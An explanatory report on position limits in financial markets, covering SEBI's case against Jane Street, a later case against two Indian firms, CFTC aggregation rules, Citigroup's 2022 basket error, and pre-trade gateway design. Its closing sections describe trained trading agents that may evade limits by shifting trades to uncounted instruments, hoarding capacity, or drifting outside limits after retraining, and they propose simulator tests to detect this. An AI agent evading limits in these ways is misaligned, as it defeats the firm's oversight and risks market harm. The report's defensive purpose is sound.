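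SEBI describes two patterns, with one day as the main example of each. A crore is 10 million rupees.

| | January 17, 2024 | July 10, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Trades in bank shares and related futures | Bought 4,370 crore by 11:47, then sold 5,372 crore | Sold 2,800 crore in the last hour |
| Short position through index options | Grew by 32,115 crore by 11:47 | 44,154 crore at the close |
| Profit on Bank Nifty options | 735 crore | 225 crore |

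On January 17 the index opened sharply lower after HDFC Bank's results. SEBI alleges that Jane Street's buying held the index up while the group sold calls and bought puts at favourable prices. The group then sold the shares and futures, losing 61.6 crore on them. The index fell and the options gained. SEBI calls this "intra-day index manipulation" and says the group did it on 15 days.

On July 10 the group sold in the last hour, without any early buying. In that hour it accounted for more than 35 percent of trading in the futures on the bank shares. The options' payout depended on the index's closing level, which is based on average share prices in the last half hour. SEBI calls this "extended marking the close" and alleges that it happened on three days in Bank Nifty and on three days in May 2025 in the broader Nifty index.

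The 32,115 crore position exceeded the 29,225 crore value of all trading in the 12 shares that day. Between January 2023 and March 2025 the group lost 288 crore on shares and about 7,400 crore on futures in India but made 43,289 crore on index options, so anyone who looked at only one instrument would have missed the purpose of the trading.

A plain count of option contracts would have gotten the direction of the group's bet wrong. In the first eight minutes of trading on January 17, the group traded options on 6.6 million index units that gain when the index rises, and options on 5.0 million that gain when it falls. Without deltas, the group appears to have made a bullish bet on 1.6 million units, worth about 7,600 crore. But many of the bullish options had strikes so far from the current price that their deltas were close to zero. Weighted by delta, the bet was bearish by 8,751 crore. The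 exchange had complained of the same mismatch in a February 2025 letter to the firm, citing "abnormally high delta positions" alongside a comparatively small net count of open contracts.

### Four companies and a change of instrument

SEBI counted the four companies together because they had the same ultimate parent, had replied jointly to its questions and had opened accounts with the same internet domain. Indian rules bar foreign portfolio investors from buying and selling the same shares on the same day. The companies in Singapore and Hong Kong were registered as such investors and held large futures and options positions. An Indian company in the group, JSI Investments, made the same-day share trades and consistently lost money on them. SEBI says setting up this company appears to have let the group get round the ban without breaking it.

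Another part of the order describes conduct that resembles Amaranth's response to NYMEX. The group had been warned in the February letter to avoid large option positions and the trading pattern that went with them. On May 15, 2025, according to SEBI, the group bought about 4,911 crore of futures on Nifty shares and 2,505 crore of index futures in the last two hours, but this time it bought no shares. Over the day, its position in Nifty options and other index contracts went from 17,126 crore short to 38,297 crore long. SEBI argues that the group gave an impression of compliance by leaving out the shares while doing the same thing through futures.

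SEBI estimated the group's illegal gains over 21 days at 4,843.57 crore rupees ($570 million; Fortune, 2025) and ordered it to put that amount in escrow. SEBI refused to deduct the losses on shares and futures, treating them as a cost of the scheme. It also barred the four companies from the market until they paid, which they did that month. A later circular from the National Stock Exchange of India quotes SEBI's statement that the ban and the asset freezes end once the money is in escrow.

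### How strong the evidence is

SEBI's main evidence that the trades moved prices comes from comparing each trade's price with that of the trade before it. If the last trade was at 100 rupees and Jane Street bought at 100.10, SEBI counts this as a push of 0.10 by the group. On this measure, the group's share purchases on the morning of January 17 pushed the index up by 49,048 points and everyone else pushed it down by 49,194, when the index stood at about 47,000. The method shows that Jane Street was trading aggressively, but it cannot show where the index would have been without the group, because it adds up thousands of tiny pushes as if none faded.

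The square-root law gives a rough alternative estimate. That day, trading in the 12 shares and their futures came to about 72,800 crore, so the morning's purchases were 6 percent of volume. With a daily volatility of 2 percent and *Y* equal to 1, the average impact is 2 percent × √0.06, or about 0.49 percent, which is 230 points. In the first eight minutes, the group bought only 572 crore of the six largest banks. The same calculation gives about 80 points for those purchases, but the index rose more than 600 points in that time.

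Selling 32,115 crore of index exposure at prices 0.49 percent higher adds at most about 160 crore. This is more than twice the loss on the shares and futures, so the alleged strategy could have been profitable, but it is far below the 735 crore the options earned. Higher volatility would raise these estimates in proportion, and the law may understate the effect of buying so quickly. Still, much of the profit that day probably came from a fall in the index that Jane Street did not cause.

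The relative size of the two positions is stronger evidence. Jane Street described its trading as "basic index arbitrage" in a July 2025 message to staff, which several news organisations reported. In an index arbitrage, a firm buys shares when they are cheaper than the options imply and sells a roughly equal amount of options. But Jane Street's option position grew by 7.3 times the amount it bought in shares and futures. At most a seventh of the options could have been one side of an arbitrage, and the rest was a bet that the index would fall.

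The firm had given SEBI a different explanation in August 2024, saying the trades were meant to "remove unwanted delta". That explanation fits the morning of January 17, when buying shares partly offset a short option position. It does not fit the afternoon, when the firm sold the shares while still short, or the last hour of July 10, unless the firm was offsetting long positions elsewhere. The group's short position grew by 16,929 crore in that last hour. SEBI attributes this mainly to buying puts and selling calls, but near expiry a falling index would also have increased the delta of options the group already held. SEBI does not say how much of the growth came from new trades.

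SEBI inferred the purpose of the trades from the loss on one side, the larger gain on the other, and the same sequence repeated on 15 days. A supervisor could look for the same pattern in a learning agent's records. The benchmark manipulator that Shearer and Rauterberg trained would have left similar evidence.

### The appeal

Jane Street appealed to the Securities Appellate Tribunal in September 2025. A year later, its lawyers told the tribunal that surveillance reports by the exchange and SEBI had found no evidence of manipulation, according to *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (Kochuveedan, 2026). If they are right, this weakens SEBI's claim that the pattern was plain in the data, though the earlier reviews may have covered less.

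The argument then turned to documents. Business Standard's *Jane Street to SAT* (2026) reports that the firm wants order logs and the identities of its counterparties, and that SEBI says it has disclosed everything it relied on. The title of VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026) gives SEBI's view of the request. The firm has a reasonable case for the logs, because nobody can estimate how much it moved the index without seeing other traders' orders. In the latest reported step, on October 21, 2026, the tribunal reserved its decision on the additional records, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). SEBI's findings were still provisional then, more than 15 months after the order.

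### Prrsaar Sampada and Chaubara Eats

On September 16, 2026, SEBI issued another interim order, against two related Indian firms, Prrsaar Sampada and Chaubara Eats. The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026) describes the allegations, which cover trades between December 2025 and June 2026 in 23 of the smaller and less heavily traded shares that have futures and options. SEBI alleges that the firms placed large option orders above and below the current price and left them waiting. They then alternately bought and sold futures on the same share, which moved the price and triggered the option orders at a profit. SEBI froze 28.12 crore rupees of alleged gains and barred the firms and four people from the market until they deposit that sum. It also barred them from trading share derivatives until the investigation ends.

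No position limit discussed so far would have stopped this. The sums are tiny compared with Jane Street's, and if the firms alternated between buying and selling, their net positions could have stayed small. The exchange's and SEBI's surveillance systems raised alerts because Prrsaar was making unusually large profits on options while losing money on futures on the same shares. A firm can compare profits by instrument for its own agents without estimating delta. This comparison would also flag some honest market makers, who routinely lose money on the futures they use as a hedge, so it is useful for choosing whom to question but not for blocking trades automatically.

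SEBI also had to add the two firms together. Prrsaar stopped trading for its own account after the exchange questioned it in February and March 2026, and the regulators later found a similar pattern in Chaubara's trades.

### India's limits in delta terms

By the time of the Jane Street order, SEBI had already begun to change how it counts. Indian exchanges had measured option positions by the full value of the contracts, so an option with almost no chance of paying out counted as much as one that moved with the index. A SEBI circular of May 29, 2025 replaced this with a delta-based sum, which SEBI calls future-equivalent open interest. For index options it set two limits at the end of the day for each trader:

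- The net position may not exceed 1,500 crore rupees.
- The gross position may not exceed 10,000 crore on either the long or the short side.

The gross limit applies to long and short positions separately, so together they can reach 20,000 crore. In February SEBI had proposed much lower limits of 500 crore net and 1,500 crore gross, but trading firms objected that they could not make markets within them. The final gross limit is almost seven times the net limit, which leaves room for a market maker with large offsetting positions.

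An end-of-day limit is weak on expiry day because the options that worried SEBI expire at the close and are no longer counted. The 44,154 crore position of July 10, 2024 would presumably have dropped out of the count minutes after it paid out.

SEBI dealt with this in a circular of September 1, 2025, which took effect a month later. During the day, a trader's net position in index options may not exceed ₹5,000 crore, and the gross limit stays at ₹10,000 crore a side. Exchanges must check positions at least four times a day at random times, including at least once between 2:45 and 3:30 p.m. If a trader is over the limit, the exchange asks why and examines the trader's trades in the shares that make up the index. Since December 6, 2025, breaches on expiry days have also led to a penalty or an additional deposit.

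Jane Street's short position on January 17, 2024 peaked at 46,621 crore just before 2 p.m., more than nine times the new intraday limit. On July 10 the group was 27,225 crore short at 2:30, so the compulsory late check would have caught it. Four checks a day could still miss a position held for only part of the morning.

The bigger gap is that the new limits cover only index options, while SEBI thinks purchases and sales of shares and futures moved the index. The exchange examines those trades only after the option position has passed a limit. This is a sensible compromise, because a single total across all the instruments would have netted Jane Street's 4,370 crore of purchases against its short options and made its position look smaller. A cap on the option position also limits the profit from moving the index. With a 5,000 crore position, a 0.49 percent move is worth only about 25 crore,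 less than half of what the group lost on shares and futures on January 17.

### Swaps in the American rules

American position limits cover the futures-equivalent total of more instruments, but for fewer underlyings. The CFTC converts options by delta and, since January 2023, has also counted "economically equivalent" swaps. A swap qualifies only if its material terms are identical to those of a future subject to a limit. The CFTC disregards differences in contract size and in how the trade is managed afterwards. It also allows delivery dates to differ by less than one day, or less than two days in natural gas, where many swaps settle the day before the future.

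The CFTC made this definition narrow because any swap that can add to a trader's total can also reduce it. Under a loose definition, a trader with 1,500 long futures and a limit of 1,000 could sell 500 of a roughly similar swap and appear to comply, while still holding 1,500 contracts in the market that the limit protects. The CFTC also wanted traders to be able to tell which swaps count without a legal dispute over each one.

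A narrow definition of which contracts count makes the limit easy to avoid. A swap that settles a few days after the future gives nearly the same exposure but does not count. Contracts that settle on a monthly average price are also exempt, which is partly justified because pushing the price on one day of a 20-day average moves the payout by only a twentieth as much. The rules count these contracts if someone uses them to willfully evade the limits, but this brings back the problem of proving purpose.

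A better CFTC rule would count near-equivalent swaps when they increase a trader's total and ignore them when they reduce it. As the example with a correlation of 0.9 showed, counting an imperfect substitute in full is almost accurate when it adds to a position but very inaccurate when it offsets one. The objection is that a company using those swaps as a genuine hedge would appear to hold more than it does and would need an exemption.

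### Cash and physical settlement in the spot month

In the spot month, the CFTC sets separate limits on cash-settled and physically settled corn, so a speculator can hold 1,200 contracts of each. Since each limit can equal a quarter of the deliverable supply, one trader's combined exposure can reach half of it.

The main argument for separate limits on physically settled and cash-settled contracts is that only holders of physically settled contracts can demand delivery and so corner the supply. If the two kinds could offset each other, a trader could buy 5,000 physically settled contracts, sell 5,000 cash-settled ones, report a total of zero and still demand 25 million bushels. The CFTC therefore does not allow this netting in the spot month. Separate limits also help companies that hedge, because speculators can take the other side of cash-settled trades without using up their limit on physically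 settled contracts.

The argument against separate limits for cash-settled and physically settled contracts is that the cash-settled contract often pays out on the price of the physically settled one. Its holder gains from a squeeze on delivery without taking part in it, and a trader with both kinds can use one to improve the payout on the other. Separate limits at the same level cap this gain, but at twice what a single combined limit would allow.

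The higher limit on cash-settled natural gas partly addresses this objection, because only speculators with no physically settled contracts can use it, so they have none to sell in the closing minutes. But Amaranth's selling on ICE suggests that pressure on a cash-settled contract can still affect the physical contract's price through arbitrage.

The CFTC could keep the separate limits and the ban on netting between them, and add a combined limit of, say, 1,800 contracts on corn positions in the same direction. A trader could still use the whole limit in either market, but not in both at once.

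## Adding up a firm's agents, venues and instruments before each order

Regulators mostly add up a trader's positions from reports after the trades. Because a firm's orders leave through its own gateway, it can do this before each order and reject any that would take the combined total past a limit. The arithmetic is simple for one agent, but when several agents trade at once on several venues, the total also depends on when the firm starts and stops counting each order.

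### The check, step by step

Suppose a firm allows itself at most *L* futures equivalents in natural gas, long or short. The gateway keeps three running numbers, all in futures equivalents:

- *P* is the position from completed trades, negative if the firm is short.
- *B* is the total size of the purchases that the firm has ordered but not yet made.
- *S* is the same for sales.

An order that would raise the total counts as a purchase and one that would lower it counts as a sale, so buying a put counts as a sale. The gateway then handles each order like this:

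1. Look up the agent and the account in a table that names who controls them. Reject the order if either is missing.
2. Convert the order to futures equivalents. Call the result *w*.
3. For a purchase, test whether *P* + *B* + *w* ≤ *L*, and if so add *w* to *B*. For a sale, test whether *P* − *S* − *w* ≥ −*L*, and if so add *w* to *S*. No other order may read or change the three numbers between the test and the addition.
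4. Send the order to the venue.
5. When part of a purchase trades, move that part from *B* to *P*. When part of a sale trades, subtract it from both *S* and *P*.
6. When the venue confirms that an order has been cancelled or has expired, subtract whatever did not trade from *B* or *S*.
7. Compare all three numbers with the records of exchanges, brokers and clearing firms, and correct them.

The legal tests of common control set the minimum for the table in step 1, and a firm can go further by grouping agents that share a model. Most firms already have the records to build the table from. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* requires a firm to know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order, mainly so that it can cancel the right orders in an emergency. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which examined ten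 British firms that trade with their own money, found that most kept a complete inventory of their algorithms, though some inventories left out who had permission to operate each algorithm.

Step 3 counts waiting orders at their worst case. Suppose the limit is 1,000, the firm is long 700, and it has purchases of 200 and sales of 400 waiting. An agent now wants to buy 150. Netting the waiting orders gives 700 + 200 − 400 + 150 = 650, and the order passes. But if the price falls, all the purchases, including the new one, may trade while the sales do not, which would leave the firm long 1,050. Step 3 leaves out the waiting sales, so the order fails.

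The same step lets a firm get back under a limit. If a change in delta raises the position to 1,100, every further purchase fails the test, but sales pass because the gateway tests them only against the short limit.

In step 6, the gateway has to wait for the venue to confirm a cancellation before it frees the order's room. Suppose the firm is long 900 with a purchase of 100 waiting, and an agent asks to cancel that purchase. If the gateway frees the 100 at once, a second agent can send a new purchase of 100 before the cancellation reaches the venue. Both orders may then trade, leaving the firm long 1,100. For the same reason, an agent that wants to enlarge a waiting order should reserve the extra amount first, and an agent that shrinks an order should get the room back only after the venue confirms the change. If a connection fails and nobody knows whether an order is still live, the gateway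 has to keep counting it.

Step 7 catches errors in the firm's own count and trades that never went through the gateway, such as a swap that a trader agreed by telephone. If the gateway shows a position of 850 and the clearing firm shows 900, the safe course is to use 900 when checking purchases and 850 when checking sales until someone explains the difference. The EU regulation requires firms to reconcile their logs with the records of venues, brokers and clearing firms, in real time where those parties supply real-time data.

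### Orders that seldom trade

Worst-case counting is hard on market makers, who place many orders and expect few to trade. One commenter on the American market access rule wanted brokers to count only completed trades. The SEC refused in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), because a firm can build up exposure very quickly by sending orders. However, it lets brokers discount waiting orders if a reasonable model shows that they are unlikely to trade, and brokers must keep checking that the model is accurate.

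Counting unfilled orders at a discount works on average but can fail when the market moves sharply. Suppose an agent has 20 buy orders waiting at different prices below the market, each for 100 contracts, and 5 percent of such orders usually trade. The full count is 2,000 contracts, and the discounted count is 100. If the price falls through all 20 levels, that single move fills every order and the agent buys all 2,000 contracts.

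Learning agents add a second difficulty, because the 5 percent comes from past behaviour, which retraining can change. If the gateway discounts every order equally, an agent trained on profit may shift towards orders priced to trade at once. These almost always fill, but they use up only a twentieth of the room they should under the limit. A firm can prevent this by counting such orders in full and discounting only those priced well away from the market. It can also set a second, looser limit on the undiscounted total, say 1,500 contracts alongside a discounted limit of 1,000.

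### Two orders at the same moment

Many gateways could perform the test and the addition in step 3 separately. The danger shows when two agents trade at once. With a limit of 1,000 and a position of 900, each agent sends a purchase of 100:

| Moment | Test first, count later | Test and reserve together |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's order arrives | Total is 900, so 1,000 passes | Total is 900, so 1,000 passes, and the total becomes 1,000 |
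| Agent 2's order arrives | Total is still 900, so 1,000 passes | Total is 1,000, so 1,100 fails |
| Orders trade | Firm holds 1,100 | Firm holds 1,000 |

Each order passes because the test, though correct, uses an out-of-date number. With ten agents instead of two, the firm could end up holding 1,900.

One standard way to make the two actions indivisible is to have a single process handle the orders in turn. Another is to use compare-and-swap, an instruction that writes the new total only if the stored total has not changed since the program read it. If it has changed, the program starts again from the current total.

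Overlaps are rare among unrelated agents. Suppose two agents each send one order a minute at random times, and a gateway takes a millisecond between testing an order and counting it. The chance that a given order from one agent falls within a millisecond of an order from the other is 2 in 60,000. An agent that sends 390 orders in a trading day would have an overlap about once in 77 days, and it would matter only if the firm were near its limit. Copies of one trained model, by contrast, receive the same prices at the same instant and often make the same decision, so their orders overlap nearly every time. A firm might never notice this fault in the gateway while it runs hand-written programs of different designs, but the fault could appear on the first day that it runs ten copies of one agent.

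### One counter or many budgets

The firm can avoid the race by dividing the limit in advance. If four agents have 250 contracts each, their total cannot exceed 1,000, however their orders overlap, and the agents don't need to communicate. The SEC accepts this approach for brokers. A broker that wants to hold a customer to $1,000,000 across five venues can set a limit of $200,000 at each. It must assume that the customer has used the full limit at every other venue, so it cannot raise the limit at one venue even if the customer has room at another. A customer who trades on only one venue therefore gets a fifth of the intended limit.

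How much capacity this wastes depends on whether the agents want it at the same time. Suppose that on any day each of the four agents wants to hold 500 contracts with probability one half, and otherwise none. The average number of contracts the firm holds is then:

| Agents | One central counter | 250 contracts each |
|---|---|---|
| Four that decide independently | 812.5 | 500 |
| Four copies that always agree | 500 | 500 |

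Dividing the limit among independent agents gives up almost 40 percent of the trading that a central counter would allow. Dividing it among copies of one agent loses no trading, because they all try to trade on the same days and the limit binds either way. Copies are also the agents most likely to send orders simultaneously, so divided budgets suit them well. Agents with different strategies benefit more from a central counter, partly because it offsets their positions against each other. Under divided budgets, if one agent is long 250 and another is short 250, both have used up their budgets although the firm's net position is zero.

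A central counter adds delay. On one machine, a test and an addition take well under a microsecond. But if the firm trades in both New York and Chicago, one of its gateways has to check a counter in the other city. Light in glass fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so the round trip of roughly 2,300 kilometres takes at least 11 or 12 milliseconds. That delay would not matter to an agent that decides once a minute, but a market maker competing with rivals who change their prices in microseconds could not operate with it.

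Many firms would do best with something in between. The central counter could give each gateway a block of 100 contracts for purchases and another for sales, which the gateway would use without checking each order with the counter. When a block ran low, the gateway would request another. With four gateways, at most 400 contracts of room on each side would go unused. To move room between gateways, the counter must take it from the first and get confirmation before giving it to the second, just as with a cancelled order. A gateway that loses contact with the counter can use up the blocks it has and then stop buying and selling, but it should always be able to cancel.

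### Which instruments to count together

A firm can start with the list of what its agents can trade. Before the firm deploys an algorithm, the EU regulation requires it to set limits on the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the number of venues it uses, and the positions it takes. These limits are meant to contain mistakes, but they also give the firm a list of every place an agent could shift its trading after reaching a cap.

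The firm should convert instruments on the same underlying to futures equivalents and add them in one sum, where long and short positions can largely cancel. For related but different contracts, such as gas at two pipelines, it can instead total the long and short positions separately and limit each total. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9, the trader who was long 900 of one contract and short 900 of the other would then count as 900 on each side. This overstates the risk, but a net position of zero would hide it.

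A firm that wants to limit price impact can take the weights from the cross-impact matrix. In the earlier example, buying 10,000 units of a contract raised its own price by 1 cent and its partner's by 0.9 cents. To keep the first contract's price from rising more than 10 cents, the firm would limit *q*₁ + 0.9*q*₂ to 100,000 units, with a matching limit for the second contract. An agent buying equal amounts could then buy up to about 52,600 units of each. These weights may be hard to estimate for contracts that seldom trade, and a plain sum is a cautious substitute as long as the agent buys both contracts.

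When a firm groups contracts by correlation, two contracts that are each closely correlated with a third may be much less correlated with each other. If contracts A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C can be as low as 0.62. A firm that keeps adding any contract close to an existing member will end up with a very wide group, in which an honest hedger reaches the limit because of trades that barely affect one another. It is better to choose one main contract for each group and admit only contracts closely correlated with it. Correlations also change in a crisis, so the firm should check them over several periods, including crises.

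### Desks that may not share information

Some desks are not allowed to know what others are doing. A bank may have to keep its own traders from learning of clients' orders, and under the CFTC's exemption for owned companies, a risk system may not pass one company's trades to the people who control the other's trading. A central counter seems to solve this, because the risk department can keep the total and tell each desk only whether its order passed.

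A rejected order can reveal how much the other desks hold. If the gateway turns down a desk's purchase of 50 contracts under a limit of 1,000, the desk can infer that the others hold more than 950 between them. A trader could find the remaining room to within one contract in about ten attempts by varying the order size. A learning agent might come to use rejections as a signal about the other desks without anyone intending it.

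Fixed budgets do not leak information in this way, because a desk's remaining capacity depends only on its own trades. The risk department can set budgets that add up to the group's limit and change them on a schedule, such as monthly, rather than in response to trading. The desks lose some capacity, but an effective barrier justifies that loss. The department must be independent of the desks, and the EU regulation already requires firms to separate trading from risk control so that nobody can conceal unauthorised trading.

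### What the rules require of a firm

The American market access rule comes closest to requiring a combined check, since its credit and capital thresholds apply in the aggregate. When commenters suggested leaving the checks to exchanges, the SEC answered that brokers could use the exchanges' tools but would remain responsible for them. The SEC also expects narrower thresholds by sector or security "where appropriate", and lets brokers decide when that is.

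FINRA found that some firms relied on several stand-alone control systems without considering them together. One firm, for example, failed to assess how many messages a customer was sending across different ports and venues. FINRA describes it as good practice to compare each child order with the market price at the time of the first one. This shows how far the whole series has moved the price, which a collar that follows the last price would miss.

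These thresholds protect the broker's solvency, but an amount that is safe for the broker can still move the market. A large broker might comfortably extend $50 million in credit to the fund that bought a million shares at $50, but under the square-root law that purchase raises the price by about 0.63 percent, three times the 0.2 percent ceiling in the earlier example. The firm therefore has to set its own limit based on impact.

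In Europe, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* comes closer to limiting market impact. Firms must adjust their market and credit risk limits as prices and liquidity change. For derivatives, they must control the largest long, short and overall position of each strategy, in units that suit the instruments. They must also be able to calculate exposure in real time for the whole firm and for each trader and client, so a firm that complies already has the figure required for the combined check.

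The regulation does not clearly require the firm to test every order against that number. The duty to calculate exposure is one of the post-trade controls. Before a trade, a firm must block orders that threaten its own risk thresholds, but it chooses the thresholds and largely decides what counts toward them. The firm must also count orders immediately, but this duty concerns orders already sent to a venue. A gateway that counted each order a moment after sending it could therefore arguably comply and still let two simultaneous orders through.

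Monitoring does not close the gap, because the regulation gives firms five seconds to generate an alert after something goes wrong. At CME Group's threshold of 500 new orders a second, an agent could send 2,500 orders in that time.

The FCA states that its 2025 review creates no new requirements, and ESMA describes its 2026 briefing as non-binding. ESMA considers it good practice for firms to measure the market impact of their own orders during the day and adjust their controls accordingly. It also tells firms to calibrate the controls for every signal an algorithm might act on, including those from machine learning. The FCA found that all ten firms it reviewed had adequate pre-trade controls and that many ran them at the internal gateway, so an order that failed could not leave the firm. Controls need to be in the right place, but a gateway that checks each order separately will still let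 through a large total split into small orders.

### Citigroup's basket of May 2022

Citigroup's London trading firm had many such controls on May 2, 2022, when a trader set out to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollars, which created orders to sell 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

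The trader checked the size in a field that should have shown the true value. But a price feed was down and the software had substituted a price of −1, so the field read −58,000,000, about what the trader expected. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that traders could override, then clicked "OK" on a second pop-up that gave the total as about $196 billion.

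The firm's controls stopped the sale in pieces:

| Stage | Stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Blocked by caps on each stock | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the execution system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

An algorithm was spreading the sales over the day, so only $1.4 billion had traded when the trader cancelled the rest, 14 minutes after entering the basket. An index of European shares fell by just over 4 percent within five minutes of the first sale. Citigroup lost $48 million, and in May 2024 the FCA fined it £27.8 million. The PRA, the Bank of England's bank supervisor, fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024).

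Two caps on each stock's order, $2 billion and 200 million shares, had blocked the 58 orders. Across 349 stocks, the $2 billion cap allowed a basket of $698 billion. The London desk had no fixed cap on the whole basket, although the firm's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error. The FCA concluded that a cap of this kind would have cancelled every order. London had a warning for baskets above $100 million, but traders could override it, and with the price feed down it showed only that the software could not find the basket's value.

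Citigroup added the $4 billion basket cap within two weeks and cut the cap on each stock to $250 million. The stock cap alone would not have been enough, since it still permits about $87 billion across 349 stocks. The basket cap would have stopped this error by a wide margin, but it is still high, at almost 70 times what the trader meant to sell and nearly three times what the firm actually sold that morning. It also applies to each basket separately, so only a limit on the running total for the desk or the firm would stop a program that kept sending $3 billion baskets.

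The trader also found the mistake from a total, at 9:07, on a screen that added up the desk's risk. The screen should have shown the desk more than $1 billion long, but it showed $800 million short and falling fast. The execution system had produced 284 alerts in the first six seconds, but the team covering for absent colleagues did not act on them. A second team's software had filtered out most of the alerts the team should have received, and that team first sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

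Although this was a typing error and not an attempt to evade a limit, it shows what happens when a firm applies its limits to each part of an order separately and releases every part that passes. A gateway that reserved capacity under the limits for the whole basket before releasing any of it would have rejected all 349 orders.

The PRA describes an earlier incident at the same firm that shows linked orders also need to pass or fail together. In May 2018 a client wanted to move 3,516,027 shares of one company from another bank. Citigroup was to buy and sell that number at the same closing price, so the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both because each exceeded its cap of €20 million per order. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase and split it in two. The first part, 2,000,000 shares, reached the closing auction, but the second part was late and nobody resubmitted the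 sale. The purchase had no price limit and no offsetting sale, so it pushed the price up and cost the firm $2.7 million. Netting the two orders in advance would have given a total of zero, while worst-case counting would have included the full purchase until the sale had traded.

### Training agents on the total that the gateway enforces

It is better to include the gateway's own figures in each agent's state than to rely on the gateway alone to block bad orders, because agents trained without the limit will behave unpredictably when they run into it. The useful figures are the room left for purchases, *L* − *P* − *B*, and the room left for sales, *L* + *P* − *S*. An action mask can then remove any order too large to pass.

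The training program should calculate these figures with the same code as the gateway. Suppose the limit is 1,000, the position is 700, and purchases of 200 are waiting. If training counted only completed trades, the agent will act as if it can buy 300 more, but the gateway will allow only 100. The agent will then get rejections in live trading that it never got in training, and its response is hard to predict. It might repeat the order, reduce it, or buy a linked contract instead.

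The room left under the limit also has to vary in training as it does in practice. If an agent trains alone, only its own trades use up the limit. The firm can replay the recorded positions of its other desks, which takes little computation, but the recorded desks do not respond to what the agent does. Training all the agents together fixes that but takes much more computation, and the results may depend on the starting conditions. Even with the right information, an agent can respond badly, as the market maker trained by Jafree and colleagues did when a large seller was active, so the firm still needs the gateway.

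An agent's reward matters as much as its state. In the earlier example, two agents rewarded for their own profits bought 400 contracts between them, when 300 would have earned the firm more. Rewarding each agent for the firm's combined profit removes the incentive to overbuy. It also removes a problem that a central counter could create, where agents compete for the same room under a limit and each gains by reserving it first. An agent might then learn to place early orders at prices far from the market just to hold capacity. This prediction is based on the incentives and could be tested in a simulator. A firm that wants to keep separate rewards can instead charge agents for the room they hold, per contract per minute.

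### Testing the total in a simulator

The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one by one and never following an order through all of them. A test of a combined limit likewise needs every agent, venue and linked instrument running together, with the gateway in place. A separate program should calculate the true total from the simulated exchanges' records, because a test that relies on the gateway's own counter will repeat any mistake in it.

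The main result is the largest combined exposure at any moment, long or short, divided by the limit. With the gateway on, this ratio should never exceed 1. If 300 independent runs produce no breach, the firm can be about 95 percent confident that the chance of one is below 1 percent a run, since the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. That holds only for conditions like those in the simulator, so the runs should include the faults that break real systems:

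| Fault | Correct result |
|---|---|
| All agents send orders at the same instant | The total stops at the limit |
| A cancellation is confirmed late | The gateway keeps counting the order |
| A price feed fails | The gateway rejects orders it cannot value |
| The gateway restarts | It rebuilds its count from exchange records before accepting orders |
| An account is missing from the table | The gateway rejects its orders |

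The firm should then run the simulation with the gateway off. If the agents peak at 950 contracts against a limit of 1,000, they have learned the limit. A peak of 2,400 means only the gateway is keeping them under the limit, and they will probably shift trades to any venue or instrument it does not count.

A third run measures that directly. The firm turns the gateway back on and adds a venue or an instrument that the gateway leaves out, such as a swap that settles a few days after the future. If, for example, the true total rises from 1,000 contracts without the swap to 1,600 with it, the agents have shifted 600 contracts outside the limit, and the firm needs to count the swap before it lets them trade it. If the total stays at 1,000, the swap may be too costly or risky to substitute for the future, and the firm can leave it out for now.

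European and British rules already require firms to run simulations in an environment separate from live trading, and to stress-test their systems every year at twice the highest message and trade volumes of the previous six months. The FCA found that some firms' simulations were unsophisticated or covered too few market conditions, and that some firms considered conduct risks mainly after trading instead of in testing. It wants firms to test across asset classes where relevant, which would reveal a shift between instruments. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendor's simulations. A vendor's simulator is unlikely to include the customer's other agents, so it probably cannot measure the customer's total.

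Firms should repeat the tests after retraining an agent. ESMA lists retraining among the changes after which firms should consider retesting, and warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose an agent retrains every night and each time moves one more percentage point of its trading into a swap that the limit doesn't count. Each version would differ little from the previous night's, but after 40 nights, 40 percent of the trading would be outside the limit. The firm should therefore compare each new version with the last fully tested one.

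Most of the firms in the FCA's review introduced algorithms slowly, and some began with small pilot trades that staff watched closely. During a pilot, the firm can keep the statistics ESMA expects on how often each control blocks an order. If an agent hits the limit 200 times a day and the number drops to zero after retraining, the agent may have learned to respect the limit or switched to instruments the limit doesn't count. The firm can tell which by checking whether the agent's positions in those instruments have grown.
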